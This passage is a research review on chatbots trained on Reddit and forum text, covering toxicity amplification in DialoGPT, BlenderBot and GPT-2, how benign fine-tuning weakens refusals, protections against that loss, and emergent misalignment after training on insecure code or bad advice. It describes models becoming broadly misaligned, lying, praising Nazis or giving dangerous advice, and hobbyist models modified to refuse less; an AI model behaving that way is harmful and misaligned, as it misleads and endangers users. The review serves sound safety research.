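Microsoft's DialoGPT was the first of these chatbots. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) treated each path through a Reddit discussion, from the opening post to a final reply, as one training example. This gave them 147 million examples from 2005 to 2017, which they used to train versions of GPT-2.

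The DialoGPT team left out many subreddits likely to contain offensive content and dropped replies that contained a phrase from a large blocklist. The blocklist applied only to the reply, so a cleanly worded reply to an abusive comment could stay in the data, whether it objected to the abuse or agreed with it. Another filter dropped bland replies, in which 90% of the three-word sequences had appeared more than 1,000 times. That filter would have caught many slogans too, so DialoGPT can't show whether training on threads amplifies them. Despite the filtering, the model's outputs were occasionally toxic, so the team withheld its code for generating replies.

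Facebook pretrained BlenderBot on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, training it to predict each one from the thread above it. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) lists nine rules for cleaning the data, none of them aimed at toxicity. One rule removed comments longer than 128 tokens, which would have excluded long rants. The team then fine-tuned the model on conversations between paid crowdworkers, who were told not to use toxic language.

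### Replies in the same threads

Roller and colleagues tested a small BlenderBot on Reddit threads it hadn't trained on and compared its replies with the human ones. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on 2,000 threads with DialoGPT and a larger BlenderBot. Both teams used a safety classifier and a list of unsafe words. The last two columns give the amplification ratios.

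| Chatbot | Human replies flagged by classifier | Model replies flagged by classifier | Ratio by classifier | Ratio by word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small BlenderBot, Reddit only | 18.5% | 17.8% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Small BlenderBot, after polite conversations | 18.5% | 9.5% | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Larger BlenderBot, Reddit only | 16.5% | 19.3% | 1.17 | 0.56 |
| Larger BlenderBot, after polite conversations | 16.5% | 10.0% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
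| DialoGPT, short replies | 16.5% | 21.4% | 1.30 | 0.01 |
| DialoGPT, at least 20 tokens | 16.5% | 10.0% | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The two BlenderBots trained only on Reddit had roughly the same toxicity rate as humans, according to the classifier. The larger one's rate was higher by a little more than twice the standard error, so it may have amplified toxicity slightly. But size doesn't seem to explain this, because a medium-sized version had a ratio of 0.96.

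The word list gives much lower ratios. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues used beam search, which favors probable wording, and any particular swear word may be less probable than a milder alternative. The models could then be as hostile as people while swearing less. The classifier may also have wrongly flagged more of the models' replies than of the human ones.

DialoGPT's two rows come from the same trained model. Requiring longer replies cut its ratio from 1.30 to 0.61, so 1.30 can't be a fixed property of what the model learned from Reddit. The comparison with human replies is also imperfect because DialoGPT was trained on filtered replies, while the human replies in the test came from a less filtered dataset.

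The result also depended on the conversations used as prompts. When the small Reddit-only BlenderBot continued polite crowdworker conversations, the classifier flagged 12.1% of its replies, compared with 3.8% of the human ones. This ratio of 3.2 doesn't measure amplification of the training data, because the model had learned from Reddit users rather than these crowdworkers and reproduced some of Reddit's habits in a politer setting. Fine-tuning it on the crowdworkers' conversations lowered its rate to 1.6%.

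### Agreement with offensive comments

A reply that contains no abuse can still be offensive if it agrees with an abusive comment. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) collected 2,000 Reddit threads and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each add a reply. Crowdworkers labeled which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with the comments before it.

Reddit users agreed with 42% of offensive comments but 13% of safe ones, a ratio of about 3.2. Both chatbots were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. They showed the same bias as the users but more weakly, which is evidence that they copied it imperfectly rather than amplified it. Crowdworkers often disagreed about which replies expressed agreement, so the labels are rough, but a classifier-based analysis of five million threads also found that users agreed with offensive comments about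 three times as often as with safe ones.

DialoGPT wrote 179 offensive replies out of 2,000 and GPT-3 wrote 389, both below the human rate in the dataset. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Baheti and colleagues inflated the human rate by choosing half of the threads for a last human comment that a classifier rated offensive. They didn't select the chatbots' replies in the same way.

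A second test used 500 threads ending in an offensive comment. Those threads had no human reply, so the human figures come from 500 similar threads. Classifiers produced these results:

| Source of replies | Offensive | Agreed with the offensive comment |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 29.8% | 21.0% |
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-3 | 41.0% | 18.6% |
| BlenderBot | 19.6% | 24.2% |

DialoGPT wrote offensive replies at almost exactly the same rate as Reddit users, even though its training data had been filtered with a blocklist. The blocklist mainly changed the wording of the offensive replies. In the 2,000 labeled threads, only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of those by Reddit users.

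GPT-3's ratio of 1.4 suggests amplification, but it came from a prompt asking the model to continue a Reddit thread, not from training on Reddit replies. Its replies were also almost twice as long as the human ones, which left more room for something offensive.

BlenderBot was the least offensive chatbot and the most agreeable. It often answered abuse with friendly openings such as "I know right?" Its polite fine-tuning had made it supportive, even of offensive comments in these threads.

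Baheti and colleagues then used controlled generation, which steers a model toward replies with chosen properties. When they fine-tuned DialoGPT on inoffensive Reddit replies, it became less offensive but agreed with offensive comments more often (18.4%, up from 13.8%). Fine-tuning on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral reduced agreement to 9.0%.

Human judges confirmed only part of this improvement. By their ratings of 250 threads, the second method reduced offensive replies from 26.0% to 18.4% and agreement from 21.2% to 17.2%. The drop in agreement is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Adding labels such as "safe" to the training replies and requesting the "safe" label during generation made less difference.

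### The people who don't reply

Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to engage with an offensive comment unless they agree with it. If so, agreement is more common among the people who reply than among everyone who reads the comment.

Suppose 1,000 people read an offensive comment, and 200 approve of it and 800 disapprove. If 10% of those who approve reply, and 2% of those who disapprove do, the thread gains 20 approving replies and 16 disapproving ones. About 56% of the replies are then approving, although only 20% of the readers approve. A model that matches the replies perfectly will agree with the comment about 56% of the time. Its amplification ratio is 1 compared with the replies and 2.8 compared with the readers.

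Training on more threads wouldn't correct this, because readers who stay silent or show disapproval only by downvoting leave no text to learn from. Cleaning the data can also remove some of the disapproval that people did write down. BlenderBot's rules excluded every deleted or removed comment along with all the replies beneath it, including any objections.

Baheti and colleagues didn't test their explanation. Users may also agree because they chose a subreddit where most people share their views, or offensive comments may provoke more opinions of every kind, including disagreement. Disagreement was about a quarter as common as agreement in the labeled data, but to learn how many people disapproved silently, researchers would have to ask readers who didn't reply.

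### Toxic answers to harmless text

A chatbot can answer a harmless message with abuse, but that alone doesn't show amplification, because people do this too. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent short posts from /pol/ and four subreddits to two chatbots, a small BlenderBot and TwitterBot, which had also trained on Reddit before fine-tuning on Twitter conversations. The researchers used Perspective to score the posts and the replies.

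Harmless /pol/ posts led to more of BlenderBot's toxic replies than toxic posts did, but only because there were many more of them. Dividing the counts by the number of posts of each kind gives these rates:

| Source of posts | Chatbot | Toxic replies to toxic posts | Toxic replies to harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | BlenderBot | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| /pol/ | TwitterBot | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| r/politics | BlenderBot | 6.5% | 1.2% |
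| r/politics | TwitterBot | 13.1% | 1.7% |

Toxic posts were more likely to get toxic replies in every row. BlenderBot also gave toxic replies to harmless posts from /pol/ about six times as often as to harmless posts from r/politics. The /pol/ posts may have raised more inflammatory subjects, or contained coded hostility that Perspective missed. The results show that toxicity depended on the prompt, but they can't show whether the chatbots amplified toxicity or copied it faithfully, because Si and colleagues didn't score human replies to the same posts.

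*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested models on sentence openings from web pages. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 48% of the harmless openings and 88% of the toxic ones. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.6% per attempt would produce the 48% figure. The real average could be higher, because some openings are riskier than others.

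More than a third of the harmless openings must have come from toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues chose equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of toxicity, so about half of the sentences were toxic, but after they cut each one in two, only about 22% of the openings were toxic on their own. A model that continued the harmless openings as the original writers did would often produce toxic text, and the headline figures don't show whether GPT-2 did so more or less often than the writers.

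GPT-2's output without a prompt gives a better idea of what it had learned. In sets of 25 samples, at least one was toxic 33% of the time, which implies a rate of about 1.6% per sample. In its training data, 4.3% of documents were toxic. The lower rate may reflect length rather than attenuation, since the samples had at most 20 tokens and whole documents have much more room for something toxic.

Further training on non-toxic web documents lowered this implied rate for GPT-2 to about 0.4% per sample, while further training on toxic ones raised it to about 10%. Even then, most short samples weren't toxic, perhaps because much of the text in a toxic document is harmless.

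GPT-2 trained on web pages rather than Reddit comments, but Reddit still influenced it because OpenAI chose the pages from links shared there. Gehman and colleagues traced at least 40,000 of the pages to r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 to the banned r/WhiteRights. In an open replica of the dataset, at least 3% of documents came from links shared on banned or quarantined subreddits, and those documents were more toxic than the rest. These findings show how a model could learn toxic content from a general web collection, but not whether it reproduced that content too often.

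### Safety recipes and their costs

Xu and colleagues tested ways to make BlenderBot safer. Crowdworkers first tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. The researchers then tested chatbots on 180 of these conversations, and human judges rated the new replies. Other people compared conversations with the original and modified chatbots and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

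| Change to BlenderBot | Acceptable replies | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Safety classifier trained on provocation attempts | 94.4% | 47% |
| Classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| Fine-tuning to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% |

The classifiers checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's, and the chatbot changed the subject when they detected a problem. The classifier trained on attempts to provoke the chatbot worked best, though the test closely resembled its training data. Only the topic classifier reduced engagement by a statistically significant amount. It avoided politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual content, so it interrupted many ordinary conversations. When the chatbot gave a bland apology instead of changing the subject, people preferred it only 40% of the time.

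The fine-tuned version needed no separate classifier after training. On Reddit threads, the share of its replies flagged as unsafe fell from 10.0% to 0.9%, but it did this by changing the subject in 66% of the threads. That may be acceptable for a general chatbot, but a model meant to represent a forum that did this would fail at its main task.

Other remedies were less effective. Blocking listed words during generation reduced the share of flagged replies only from 10.0% to between 7.9% and 9.1%, because the model could be offensive without those words. For a smaller model, removing unsafe exchanges from the Reddit training data kept 70% of the data and reduced flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing every author with more than 12% unsafe posts kept only 30% of the data and reduced the rate only to 11.1%, since many of the remaining authors were occasionally toxic.

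The effect of polite fine-tuning on safety depended on the prompt. It roughly halved BlenderBot's flagged replies on ordinary Reddit threads, but in the provocation test, 55.0% of the fine-tuned model's replies were acceptable, compared with 57.2% for the Reddit-only version.

### What replaced these chatbots

By 2022, Meta, formerly Facebook, was starting from a general language model. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot built on a model that was pretrained on Reddit, books, web pages and other text, then fine-tuned on many tasks, including internet search and dialogue safety.

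Some newer open models use far less raw Reddit conversation. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the main training mix of OLMo 2 has seven sources, including web pages, academic papers and code, but no separate Reddit collection. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes removing posts from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit subreddits and having a model rewrite the remaining posts as academic questions and answers. In *Olmo 3* (2025), synthetic Reddit "flashcards" make up 5.9% of a 100-billion-token mix used after the main training. Rewriting probably preserves some of the facts in the posts but loses the way users reply to one another.

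The change isn't universal, as *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses small research models whose training mix is 11.9% Reddit text. Access to that text is also in dispute. Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) reports that a judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* covers another case, in which Reddit accuses SerpApi of scraping its content to sell to Perplexity for AI training.

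In recent tests, toxic continuation still depends strongly on the prompt. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, the open model Gemma 7B had a toxicity probability of 98% after toxic prompts and 21% after harmless ones. Some models, including instruction-tuned ones, were below 5% after harmless prompts. Safety training doesn't remove the problem in small models. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave toxic responses to 34% to 40% of prompts from ToxiGen, a set built around subtle hate speech.

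Researchers also still use RealToxicityPrompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gives reasoning models 1,200 of its toxic prompts with instructions to continue the text, be toxic or avoid toxicity. This separates the effects of the instructions and the prompt, but the scores come from Perspective, which is about to shut down. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language-model judge instead.

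## How fine-tuning on forum text weakens refusals

Fine-tuning an assistant on a forum's posts can undo part of its safety training. This was not an issue for GPT-4chan because GPT-J, the model it was fine-tuned from, had no safety training.

Losing refusals can raise the amplification ratio without causing amplification. Suppose a researcher tests a forum model on 2,000 threads where 12% of the real replies are toxic. In 200 of the threads, half of the real replies are toxic and the model politely declines to answer. In the other 1,800, it writes as the members do. Its toxic share is then 7%, a ratio of 0.58. If more training removes the refusals and the model writes like the members in all 2,000 threads, its toxic share rises to 12%, the same as the forum's, and the ratio rises to 1.

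### Harmless data can be enough

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two assistants on Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both.

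How much harmless data weakens refusals depends on the kind of data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models. In the main set of seven models, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Fine-tuning on math problems or medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, although math problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model.

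### Three explanations

One explanation is forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned in safety training. The simplest version of this explanation predicts that a fine-tuned model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Refusals depend on the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". It also found that safety-trained models and their base versions differed most in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of harmful answers.

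Even a base model can continue a refusal if its answer starts with one. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" don't usually go on to help. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings likely after harmful requests.

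Forum members rarely open a reply with "I cannot fulfill your request", so fine-tuning on their posts makes the model less likely to begin that way. If refusals depend on these opening words, they should weaken quickly, data with a very different style of answer should weaken them most, and protecting the first few tokens should prevent much of the loss.

The persona explanation is that the model learns to write as a kind of person who never refuses. If so, refusals and other signs of character should change together, and a hostile forum should do more damage than equally unfamiliar but polite text. Alpaca's effect also fits this explanation, because its helpful answers portray someone who nearly always complies.

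Cao and colleagues tested for the simplest form of forgetting, in which a fine-tuned model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated them about as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points, compared with 87% in the others.

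So the models still represented harmful requests as harmful, but this had less effect on the state from which they began their answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns recognized harm into a refusal. This is good evidence against the simplest form of forgetting and fits the opening-words explanation well. It doesn't rule out the persona explanation, since a model imitating someone who didn't mind helping could also represent the harm. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In the models with weakened refusals, the separation at the end of the request fell to 84% on requests from other sources.

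In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. The resulting model was much less harmful than versions trained on the datasets' original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. This shows that most of the harm comes from the new text rather than from fine-tuning itself. But a model's own answers contain little new content, few new openings and no new speaker, so the result fits all three explanations and can't distinguish between them.

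### Complying and being abusive

Complying with a harmful request and using abusive language are different behaviors. A model can politely explain how to commit fraud, or insult someone who asked for a recipe. A forum model's toxicity ratio is calculated from its rate of abusive language, but its refusal rate matters to anyone who lets strangers give it instructions.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested small open models for abusive language. They gave the models 2,400 text openings, many chosen because they were severely toxic, and used a hate-speech classifier to score up to 50 tokens of each continuation. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a dataset with no intentionally toxic text, and repeated the test.

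| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on Dolly reversed nearly all of the reduction in toxicity from instruction tuning. Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than its base version. Llama 2's toxicity hardly changed, although Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning the same model on Dolly made it comply with more harmful requests.

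Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that hobbyists had modified to refuse less. One based on Llama 2 produced toxic text 10% of the time, but one based on Gemma 2 did so only 0.8% of the time, close to the original's 0.6%. A model can evidently refuse less and still produce little toxic text when it continues a passage.

Fraser and colleagues also found, within a single test, that a model can comply more often without its answers becoming much more toxic. They gave models 440 unsafe requests, some of which asked for hate speech. When a model complied with a hate speech request, they scored its answer with Perspective. As training continued, a Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average. A Llama model complied more often, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little. When a user asked for insults to use at a family dinner, the Llama model technically complied by offering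 a harmless remark about the economy, which scored 0.04, while the Mistral model gave a list of insults that scored 0.90.

### How much the measurements vary

A single fine-tuning run can overstate or understate how much safety a model has lost. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their two models five times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Results also varied between repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model, generally more than between repeated tests of the original.

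Cao and colleagues found similar variation in larger models. Three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 percentage points, but in one set they differed by 26. If a developer compares one forum model with one control model and finds a 5-point difference in compliance, the forum's posts may not be the cause.

It's also unclear whether longer training weakens refusals further. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, compliance either kept rising over five passes or stayed at its new, higher level. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that more passes didn't necessarily increase harmfulness, perhaps because overfitted models also became worse at giving harmful answers. Much of the damage seems to come early. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, compliance typically rose by 22 points over 1,600 examples, and 9 of those points came in the first 200 examples,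 fewer than even a small forum archive contains.

Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the base versions. If they used the base versions, the models had less safety training to lose, and the experiment is better evidence about measurement noise than about how much an assistant's refusals weaken.

### The closest test with forum text

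Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, studied a case closer to a forum model. They wanted a model that could calm disputes on Reddit, so they told an instruction-tuned Llama 2 13B to act as a moderator and reply respectfully to 128 toxic comments from five political subreddits. Some versions also received earlier comments from the thread or from the user.

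The researchers fine-tuned versions of the model on combinations of three datasets:

- **MultiCONAN** has 500 pairs of hateful messages and replies that argue against them.
- **Reddit interventions** are 2,974 toxic comments paired with replies people wrote to discourage them.
- **Ordinary Reddit pairs** are comments and replies from the same five subreddits. The paper gives their number as about 7,500 in one place and about 5,000 in another.

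The table shows the results for the seven versions that people also evaluated. A reply counted as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5.

| Fine-tuning data | Extra information in the prompt | Toxic replies | Replies without moderating language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three versions) | None, thread, or thread and user history | 0% | 0% |
| MultiCONAN and ordinary Reddit pairs | None | 13.3% | 80.5% |
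| MultiCONAN and ordinary Reddit pairs | Thread and user history | 8.6% | 90.6% |
| Reddit interventions | User history | 5.5% | 35.9% |
| MultiCONAN and Reddit interventions | User history | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Each version gave only 128 replies, so 13.3% is 17 replies and 3.1% is four. The highest toxicity score from any of the three untuned versions was 0.43. The version tuned on MultiCONAN alone produced one toxic reply, or 0.8%.

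Cima and colleagues attribute the toxicity to the ordinary Reddit pairs. In a statistical model of all the versions, adding these pairs multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. They also checked whether the model was copying the abusive user whose past comments it had seen. Copying was not the main cause, since versions tuned on the Reddit pairs gave toxic replies 9.9% of the time without the user's history and 7.6% with it.

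The Reddit pairs can't be the only source of the toxicity, because the last two versions in the table weren't tuned on them. Tuning on the interventions alone raised the average toxicity score from 0.05 to 0.14, even though only 1.5% of that dataset was over the toxicity threshold. The prompts may have contributed, since each contained a toxic comment. A tuned model sometimes copied eight or more words of the comment into its reply, which could repeat its abuse.

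Fine-tuning also made the model worse at its task of moderating. The untuned versions wrote replies averaging 56 to 74 tokens and appealed to civility. Those tuned on the Reddit pairs wrote replies averaging 17 to 19 tokens and mostly joined the argument as an ordinary user would. An abusive reply is a failure for a moderator, though it might be an accurate imitation if the model were meant to simulate r/politics.

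This study doesn't show amplification. About 19.4% of the Reddit pairs were over the toxicity threshold, compared with 13.3% and 8.6% of replies from the two model versions in the table that were trained on those pairs. These figures give ratios of 0.69 and 0.44, which are rough because the model was told to be respectful and the Reddit users weren't. The study also doesn't measure refusals, since none of the prompts asked for anything harmful.

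### Refusals after training on tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested compliance after training on social media posts. They trained four instruction-tuned models on tweets, then on 5,000 Alpaca examples so that the models would still follow instructions. Before this training, Llama 3 8B scored 61.4 out of 100 for risk on a set of harmful instructions. It scored 68.0 when trained on long tweets that nobody had liked, shared or answered, and 88.8 when trained on short, popular ones.

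Training on Alpaca can weaken refusals by itself, so it may explain some of the increase over the original model. It can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the two groups of tweets, because both versions had the same Alpaca training. When the researchers instead sorted tweets by quality, the gap nearly vanished. The risk score was 83.8 after high-quality tweets and 84.4 after junk, so the risk can rise even when the training content isn't bad.

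The results give the persona explanation only mixed support. On a multiple-choice personality test, the model's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after fine-tuning on the long, unpopular tweets and to 75.7 after the short, popular ones. Its risk score rose in the same order. But compared with the long, unpopular tweets, the high-quality tweets led to a lower psychopathy score, 25.8, and a higher risk score. If one new persona caused both changes, the two scores should have moved together more consistently.

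### Why hobby models are weak evidence

Some models trained on 4chan data already refused less before that training began, so their lack of refusals may not come from the 4chan data. Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026), a page from a model-hosting company, describes an assistant with a talent for "shitposting" and very little censorship. The assistant's developer started from a model labeled "Abliterated", a hobbyist term for a model modified to refuse less.

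If Assistant_Pepe answers a request that most assistants would refuse, the earlier modification may be the whole reason. To isolate the effect of the later training, a researcher would have to give the same requests to Assistant_Pepe and the model it was directly fine-tuned from. Comparing Assistant_Pepe with an ordinary Llama assistant would combine the effects of both changes.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

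The simplest protection is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues (2023) did this with Alpaca before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. Adding 500 examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the model's original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 didn't lower it further (22.1%).

Ordinary instruction data, such as Alpaca and Dolly, is a poor substitute for examples of refusals because it can preserve a forum model's ability to follow requests while its refusals weaken. Xing and colleagues found that further instruction tuning only partly repaired the damage that training on tweets had done to their models' abilities.

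Smaller updates also weaken refusals less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning, up from 0.7% originally. Qi and colleagues found that lower learning rates and larger batches generally reduced the damage too. But a model that changes less may also learn less about the forum, so its toxicity rate may stay closer to the original assistant's than to the forum members'.

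*RefusalGuard* (2026) limits how much fine-tuning can change the parts of a model's internal representations that matter for refusals. After fine-tuning on math problems, models trained this way stayed much safer than those trained with standard LoRA. The protection can reduce performance somewhat. In a separate test with harmful training data, a protected model's math accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 72.5% for standard LoRA.

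A developer can also strengthen the original safety training so that it affects later parts of an answer. When Qi and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2, the model lost less safety during later fine-tuning on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ordered training examples in stages for the same purpose. Its method suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

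The opening-words explanation suggests a more direct protection, which is to penalize changes to the first five tokens of an answer more heavily than changes to the rest. The 2024 study tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with three harmless datasets. The scores for summaries and database queries measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer, and the math score is the percentage of problems answered correctly.

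| Training data | Harmful answers, standard | Harmful answers, protected | Task score, standard | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Math problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The original model gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time, so the method prevented most of the increase in harmful answers with little loss of performance on the first two tasks. It may work less well for a forum model. A summary can open in much the same way whoever writes it, but the first five tokens of a 30-token forum reply often determine whether it will be an insult, a slogan or a friendly answer. If those tokens must stay close to what a polite assistant would write, the model will probably produce the forum's ruder openings too rarely.

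## Changes in behavior beyond the forum's style

A model tuned on a hostile forum might only talk like the forum's members, or it might also behave worse on questions the forum never discussed. The amplification ratio doesn't distinguish between these. For example, a model with a toxicity ratio of 1 could give dangerous advice about treating a burn without changing the ratio, because the comparison doesn't include that question.

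"Emergent misalignment" is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. The evidence comes from models fine-tuned on code, bad advice, swearing and tweets, not on a hostile forum's posts.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had an unrequested, undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another language model score the answers. The tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. In a 2026 follow-up study, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues put the share of misaligned answers at 20%, or 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

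The original experiment had two controls. One model was trained on secure code written for the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the ordinary questions. The second control is more informative because it changed only the requests, and it suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

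If that also holds for forum posts, training on isolated posts instead of whole threads removes the evidence that some insults are jokes.

The effect varies between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no emergent misalignment in another Qwen model. Among the open models it tested, those that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment (r = −0.60).

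### The persona explanation

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each of which tended to respond to a particular kind of text.

Researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. They compared the activity of each of the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions, and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had increased. To find out which of these affected behavior, they strengthened them one at a time. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misalignment.

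The strongest feature was the one labeled "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although no misalignment showed up yet in the models' answers to the test questions.

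Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, some of them malicious, because it has to predict text from many sources. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice about cars, so when the model is trained on such advice, writing more like that character lowers the training loss. The model then gives bad advice on other subjects too, because the character would.

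Fine-tuning on a hostile forum's posts could plausibly strengthen the same feature. The web text that activated it most was usually toxic speech by morally questionable people, such as captured German airmen joking about their attacks. Users' requests for offensive jokes also activated it.

Wang and colleagues easily reversed the effect in a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment to 0.1%, and training on the same number of correct health answers lowered it to 0.5%.

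### Training on claims the model doesn't believe

Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even when the training text doesn't sound malicious. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. For math, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on the mildest errors and over 60% after training on the worst.

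They also measured persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, and found that dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism increased most. They propose that the misalignment comes from the model asserting things it still represents as false.

In a second test, the researchers trained models on false versions of 12 recent events. In one dataset, the model simply asserted the false version, while another dataset described a world in which it was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, apparently because the model came to believe the false version.

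Members of a forum devoted to a conspiracy theory write as believers and fill in the details of their world, so their posts may resemble the second dataset more than the first. An assistant tuned on short answers that assert the theory might therefore become more misaligned than one tuned on the forum's own posts, though nobody has tested this.

### What happened with human-written data

Language models generated most of the training data in these experiments. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o on text and code written by people. Some datasets were flawed, including insecure code from public projects, wrong math solutions, and questions and answers that lacked context or broke OpenAI's rules. Others contained good examples of the same kinds of material.

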